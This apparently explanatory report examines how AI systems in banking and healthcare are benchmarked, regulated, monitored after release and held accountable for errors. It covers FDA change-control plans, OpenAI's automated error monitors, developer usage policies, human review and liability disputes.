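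The sample answer gave the correct ratio, 91.9%, but received 60 points out of 100. The graders expected it to state that Centene owed no rebate in either year. Instead, it stated that the company as a whole was above the thresholds but that some of its plans owed rebates.

The sample answer was probably right. Insurers calculate these rebates separately for each state and type of plan, and the answer cited a $294 million liability for them on Centene's balance sheet at the end of 2025. An analyst who looked only at the 91.9% would conclude that Centene owed its customers nothing. The question seems to have at least two answers, although Vals AI designed its questions to have a single, unambiguous one. A bank should therefore have its own analysts read some of the failed answers before it relies on a benchmark score.

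### What regulators ask of firms

In June, PYMNTS reported that US bank examiners had started to ask about AI during routine examinations (2026, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*). In October, six people familiar with the matter described growing efforts by regulators to contain AI's risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a common set of questions, document requests and risk levels that their examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

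In 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a scheme called AI Live Testing for firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system with real customers. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The regulator and its technical partner advise firms on questions such as how to measure the system's performance and what to monitor, but firms must still follow the FCA's existing rules. The scheme lets the regulator see problems before a full launch. However, a successful trial at one bank does not mean the FCA has approved the underlying model, which another bank might use for a different job.

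In 2024 FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. Firms must supervise how their employees use it and are responsible for what they send to customers. For example, if a meeting tool drafts a message promising a client a guaranteed return and an adviser sends it, the firm is still responsible for the message.

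### Investment advice from a chatbot

A US broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must act in that customer's best interest. Companies that give investment advice for pay generally have to register as investment advisers and owe their clients duties of care and loyalty. These duties also apply when software produces the advice.

The rules are less clear for a general chatbot. US law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, and exempts publishers of general, impersonal commentary. ChatGPT subscribers pay for help with recipes and homework as well as shares, so it is unclear whether their fees count as compensation for investment advice. But if a user describes their savings and asks whether to sell a particular stock, the answer is hard to class as impersonal commentary.

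British consumers have less protection when they use a general chatbot than when they use an authorized adviser. The FCA has warned that the country's financial ombudsman and compensation scheme do not cover advice from general-purpose AI tools.

In November 2025, the consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and other everyday matters to six AI tools. One question asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not correct the mistake, and their advice could have led a saver to break the tax rules. The test included too few questions about money to give an error rate for financial advice, and the tools have changed since. But the mistake was realistic, and a saver who makes it has no reason to look up the limit, which a professional adviser would be expected to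 know.

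## Who checks a system after release, and who answers for its errors?

After release, developers look for errors across huge numbers of conversations, while hospitals, law firms and banks check the answers their own staff use. Developers' contracts and policies leave most of the responsibility for a wrong answer with the customer. Groups that represent hospitals and doctors want regulators to move more of that responsibility back to the developers.

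### When the model changes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare on GPT-5.2 in January 2026 and ChatGPT for Clinicians on GPT-5.4 in April. In July it opened Health in ChatGPT, the successor to ChatGPT Health, to adults in the United States. Paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol and free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers from different models.

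A validation result applies to the version that was tested, but it is also some evidence about the next version, which usually keeps most of the old one's abilities and often does better on average. Every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, for example. But an update can introduce new errors even when it raises the average. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 of its own cases, and the old version fails 50 while the new one fails 40. The update may have fixed 10 cases and broken none, or fixed 30 and broken 20. The score is the same either way, but in the second case doctors who have learned where the old version fails will meet 20 failures they don't expect.

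The product around the model changes too. In January, users had to open a separate space for the full benefit of ChatGPT Health, but people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. OpenAI therefore now lets ChatGPT use a user's connected medical records in any conversation, with the user's permission. Mount Sinai's January test covers neither the current models nor this way of using them. The change may also bring new errors, because a record can still list a drug that the patient has stopped taking. OpenAI reports that physicians tested the July product extensively, but its announcement doesn't say how many conversations they tested or what share went wrong.

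### Three ways to handle an update

The simplest remedy is to keep using the tested version. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate for the right to do this, known as version pinning, and for notice of changes. With pinning, the original test results still apply, but only while the developer offers the old version, and that version's faults remain too. Someone using ChatGPT at home can't rely on pinning.

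A deployer can also rerun a fixed set of tests after each change, as Morgan Stanley does. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly test would be enough to catch a cloud supplier that changed a model without notice. Repeating an existing test takes little effort, but a small test misses rare errors. The deployer has to decide in advance how large a drop in the score should stop the update, because a model's answers vary somewhat from run to run.

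Makers of medical devices have a third option, the predetermined change control plan. In it, the maker tells the FDA which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, UpDoc's plan for its insulin software lets the company add languages but not new dosing logic.

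Such plans suit changes that the device maker controls. They are harder to write for a new version of someone else's model, because the device maker doesn't know what the new version will do differently. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how device makers should detect and evaluate such updates. The agency is considering a range of controls, from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorization before the change.

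The three remedies work best together. A hospital can pin the tested version, run its test suite on the successor and switch only if the successor passes. Under a change control plan, a regulator would also agree to what counts as passing. Some errors will still get through, which is why the National Health Council, a patient advocacy group, wants any flexible route for modifying devices to come with strong monitoring after release.

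### Monitoring conversations after release

CTA, a consumer technology trade group, told the FDA that health care has few established protocols for who should monitor generative AI tools, or how. Included Health, Google's partner in the randomized study of virtual care, reports that it gave an AI assistant to half of its patients for seven weeks, and that staff reviewed every clinical interaction by hand each day (Included Health, 2026). The assistant sorted questions into standard, high-risk and emergency, and passed the riskier ones to clinicians. Unnecessary handoffs of standard questions fell by 65%. The company says that safety stayed high, but its announcement gives no error rate.

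Few companies could sustain clinician review of every message, and a large developer couldn't do it at all. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week. Checking just one billion a week, at one minute each, would take more than 400,000 full-time clinicians.

OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for possible factual errors in health responses while protecting users' privacy. In June 2026 it reported that the share of responses flagged for at least one possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not publish the starting rate or the monitors' accuracy, so it is hard to tell how many errors remain.

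If the monitor flagged 10% of responses at first, a 71% fall would leave 2.9%, or 29 million in every billion. If it flagged 0.1% at first, the same fall would leave 290,000 in every billion. A regulator would probably react very differently to these two results.

The monitor's accuracy matters because a new model can make errors that are harder to detect. In this invented example, the monitor never flags a correct response, but it catches a smaller share of the new model's errors:

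| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a real error, per 1,000 | 50 | 29 | −42% |
| Share of these that the monitor catches | 80% | 40% | |
| Flagged responses, per 1,000 | 40 | 11.6 | −71% |

The 71% could also understate the improvement. If the monitor wrongly flags the same small share of correct responses in both periods, these false alarms hide part of the fall in real errors. The figure would also change if people asked different questions, or if answers became shorter and had fewer claims to check.

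Some of the improvement is probably real. GPT-5.5 Instant reached free users in May, during or just before the two months in question, and physicians found fewer missed warning signs in its answers than in those of older models. But a monitor for factual errors may not detect missing advice, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. OpenAI could make its figure much more useful by having physicians check a random sample of flagged and unflagged responses from users who agree. The sample would show how many errors the monitor misses and how many of its flags are false alarms.

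### How errors reach the developer

Monitoring covers only the conversation, so developers depend on other people to learn whether a patient took the wrong dose. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* asks users to report inaccurate or harmful answers by email or with a thumbs-down button. These channels work when the user recognizes the error, but a patient who stays at home with worsening asthma because a chatbot called it non-urgent may never connect the outcome with the advice.

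Hospitals are better placed to recognize errors, but their reports may have to pass through several organizations to reach the developer. At Groningen, a doctor who found a false statement in a discharge summary would probably tell the hospital's software team, which would tell Epic, which might or might not tell OpenAI. Someone would also have to remove the patient's details or have permission to share them. When a lawyer files a document citing an invented case, the court deals with the lawyer, and the developer may learn about it from the news.

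Medical device manufacturers must report adverse events to the FDA, and US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that the reporting form only has categories such as malfunction, injury and death. It has no field for an AI-specific cause, such as a difference between the patients in the training data and those the device now serves. A hospital could report that a patient received too much insulin without anyone recording that the model had been updated the day before.

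These duties don't cover products that aren't medical devices, and OpenAI presents its consumer health service as such a product. Where the duties do apply, they fall on the device's manufacturer and the hospital that uses it, so the developer of the model inside may hear about an injury only if its customer passes the report on. Their contract should therefore require both sides to share reports of serious errors.

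### Professional advice in the usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid customers to build or offer tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Customers may not suggest that the AI has professional credentials. They also need human review before they automate high-stakes actions in areas including medicine, law, insurance and credit.

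The previous version, from October 2025, banned the "provision" of such advice more generally. The law firm Baker Donelson noted at the time that ChatGPT would keep answering medical and legal questions, and saw the change as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. The new wording applies more clearly to companies that build tools for others. A start-up that sells a symptom checker based on OpenAI's models may need to involve a doctor, while OpenAI itself explains laboratory results to individual users without one. OpenAI says its product supports professional care and doesn't replace it. But explaining a result is hard to distinguish from giving advice, as ChatGPT Health's answers to the asthma patient showed.

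Anthropic's rules are more detailed. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" certain recommendations before they reach someone who might rely on them, and must have the authority to change them. This person needs a license if the law requires one for the work, and remains responsible for the accuracy of what the individual receives. The individual must also be told that AI was involved. The rules cover, for example:

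- diagnosing a condition or changing the dose of a drug;
- advising someone on a specific legal matter, or preparing documents for them to file;
- recommending that someone buy or sell a particular investment;
- approving or refusing a loan.

The review requirement doesn't cover general information or internal drafts that aren't the final recommendation. A hospital could therefore use Claude to summarize notes for its staff without review, but a doctor would have to check a discharge letter that tells the patient to stop taking a drug. An insurer may pay a claim automatically but not refuse one. In an earlier update, Anthropic limited its high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses and excluded dealings between businesses. The current rules apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation. Anthropic doesn't explain how they apply when people ask about their own test results.

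Developers also use disclaimers to place some responsibility on consumers. OpenAI tells users of Health in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes and that they should discuss medical decisions with their health care provider. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to protect themselves from claims by shifting liability to users. OpenAI's contract for medical customers likewise required them to test the service for accuracy.

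A contract between a developer and a hospital governs what the two owe each other, but an injured patient who didn't sign it may still sue either of them. Similarly, Nippon Life, a third party, sued OpenAI over the effects of its chatbot's answers.

### How well human review works

Both companies rely on a human reviewer as the main safeguard, but evidence from discharge summaries is mixed on how well reviewers catch errors. In the emergency department audit, five of six physicians removed the invented details. At NYU Langone, however, even after editing, software drafts tended to contain more false statements than doctors' drafts.

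Review clearly reduces errors but does not eliminate them. If one draft discharge letter in 50 contains a false detail and reviewers miss one in six of these, one letter in 300 goes out with an error. A hospital that discharges 30,000 patients a year would send about 100 such letters. Both rates come from very small samples, so the real figure could be several times higher or lower.

Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. To notice that a letter leaves out a follow-up scan, the doctor has to remember the scan or reread the record. Rereading takes time, and doctors in Stanford's pilot saved at most three minutes per summary even though they weren't required to reread the record. A hospital's expected time savings may therefore depend on doctors checking less thoroughly than the hospital assumed in its safety case.

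Review may also get worse as the tool gets better. A doctor who has approved 300 good drafts in a row may start to skim. Researchers call this tendency to trust a machine too readily "automation bias", and the FDA's discussion paper lists it among the things companies should test. A hospital could measure it by adding known errors to practice drafts and counting how many its doctors find. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires customers to do this, although Anthropic's demand for "meaningful" review is hard to enforce without some way to measure how well people review.

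### The dispute over accountability

In October 2026, doctors' and hospitals' groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, Vaidya reports. The American Hospital Association, which sent its recommendations on 19 October, had made a similar case in its letter the year before. It wrote that vendors must answer for the "ongoing integrity" of what they sell, because hospitals can't see inside the models well enough to find their flaws. The association wants standards that specify what vendors should measure, which results should trigger further checks and what vendors must tell users.

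The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' association in the US, wants to limit doctors' liability for errors made by AI. According to the AMA, federal health officials have already finalized a rule that requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. Doctors may struggle to meet this requirement. A doctor in a small practice sees too few patients to detect that a tool works less well for one group, while the developer may have data from thousands of practices.

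This argument is strong, especially for errors that come from the model itself, because the developer decides when to update the model and is the only party that can fix a fault for every customer at once. If developers bore more of the cost of errors, they would also have more reason to look for them. Some technology businesses agree at least in part. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, called for manufacturers to be accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

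One argument for leaving more responsibility with deployers is that a developer doesn't see the patient or control how a hospital uses its model. Stanford got better summaries from the same model by changing the workflow, and Penda's clinicians resolved more alerts after coaching. If a hospital gives a good model an outdated medication list, or gives doctors no time to check its drafts, the developer can't prevent the resulting errors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model developers, wants the FDA to consider whether a human reviews the output, how qualified that person is and how urgent the situation is. Another argument is that society licenses professionals because it expects them to use their own judgment, and a doctor who could pass all blame to a supplier would have less reason to use it.

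The two cases are mostly about different errors, so they overlap less than the dispute suggests. A developer should answer for how the model behaves on the tasks it advertises and for the effects of its updates. A hospital should answer for the data it supplies, the way it sets up the tool and the time it gives its staff. A doctor should answer for mistakes that a reasonable check would catch, but not for those that could be found only by redoing the whole job. Responsibility is hardest to assign for products like the one at Groningen, where a third company chose the model and kept its instructions secret. That company had more control over the output than the hospital or OpenAI, and should bear more of the responsibility.

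The hospital association wants the FDA to exempt administrative AI and software that supports clinicians' decisions from any new monitoring standards, since Congress excluded much of this software from the definition of a device. The exemption would leave a gap, because many hospitals use general-purpose models for these tasks. Vendors would have no new duty to monitor the tools, and hospitals would still have to check them.

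### What a hospital can test for itself

Stanford researchers built MedHELM, a benchmark that tests language models on real clinical tasks. It is useful to other hospitals partly because it is open. Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care told Fierce Healthcare that open frameworks allow several institutions to share test data and verify one another's results. A hospital with no AI researchers can use such results to rule out weak models, but it still has to find out how well a finished product works with its own records, abbreviations and patients.

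A hospital could run a basic local test inexpensively by copying Grolleau and colleagues' checklist for discharge summaries. If physicians take 20 minutes per patient to choose the three essential facts, a test with 30 patients needs about ten hours of their time. An AI grader can then check the summaries for those facts, and the hospital can repeat the test cheaply after every update. With only 90 facts, a score of 90% would have a margin of error of at least six points either way, so the test would reveal a serious decline but not a slight one. It also wouldn't measure invented details unless somebody compared the summaries with the records.

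The American Hospital Association reports that many rural and other hospitals with few resources haven't adopted AI tools, partly because they lack the staff to oversee them. It asks the federal government for training, technical help and possibly grants. These hospitals' patients may also have the most to gain. ATA Action argues that regulators should compare an AI tool with the care patients would get without it, which in some rural areas means a wait of several months or no care at all. Comparing the tool with a long wait or no care is fair when a patient has no other option, but it would be wrong for a patient who could have seen a nurse the same day and used a chatbot because it was easier.

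Shared testing would help small hospitals more than asking each of them to build its own tests. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA is considering whether qualified independent organizations could run benchmarks and maintain the test data for device makers. If such an organization also published its results and repeated the tests after each model update, a rural hospital would need to check only local conditions, such as whether the tool reads the hospital's records correctly and whether night staff have time to review the output.
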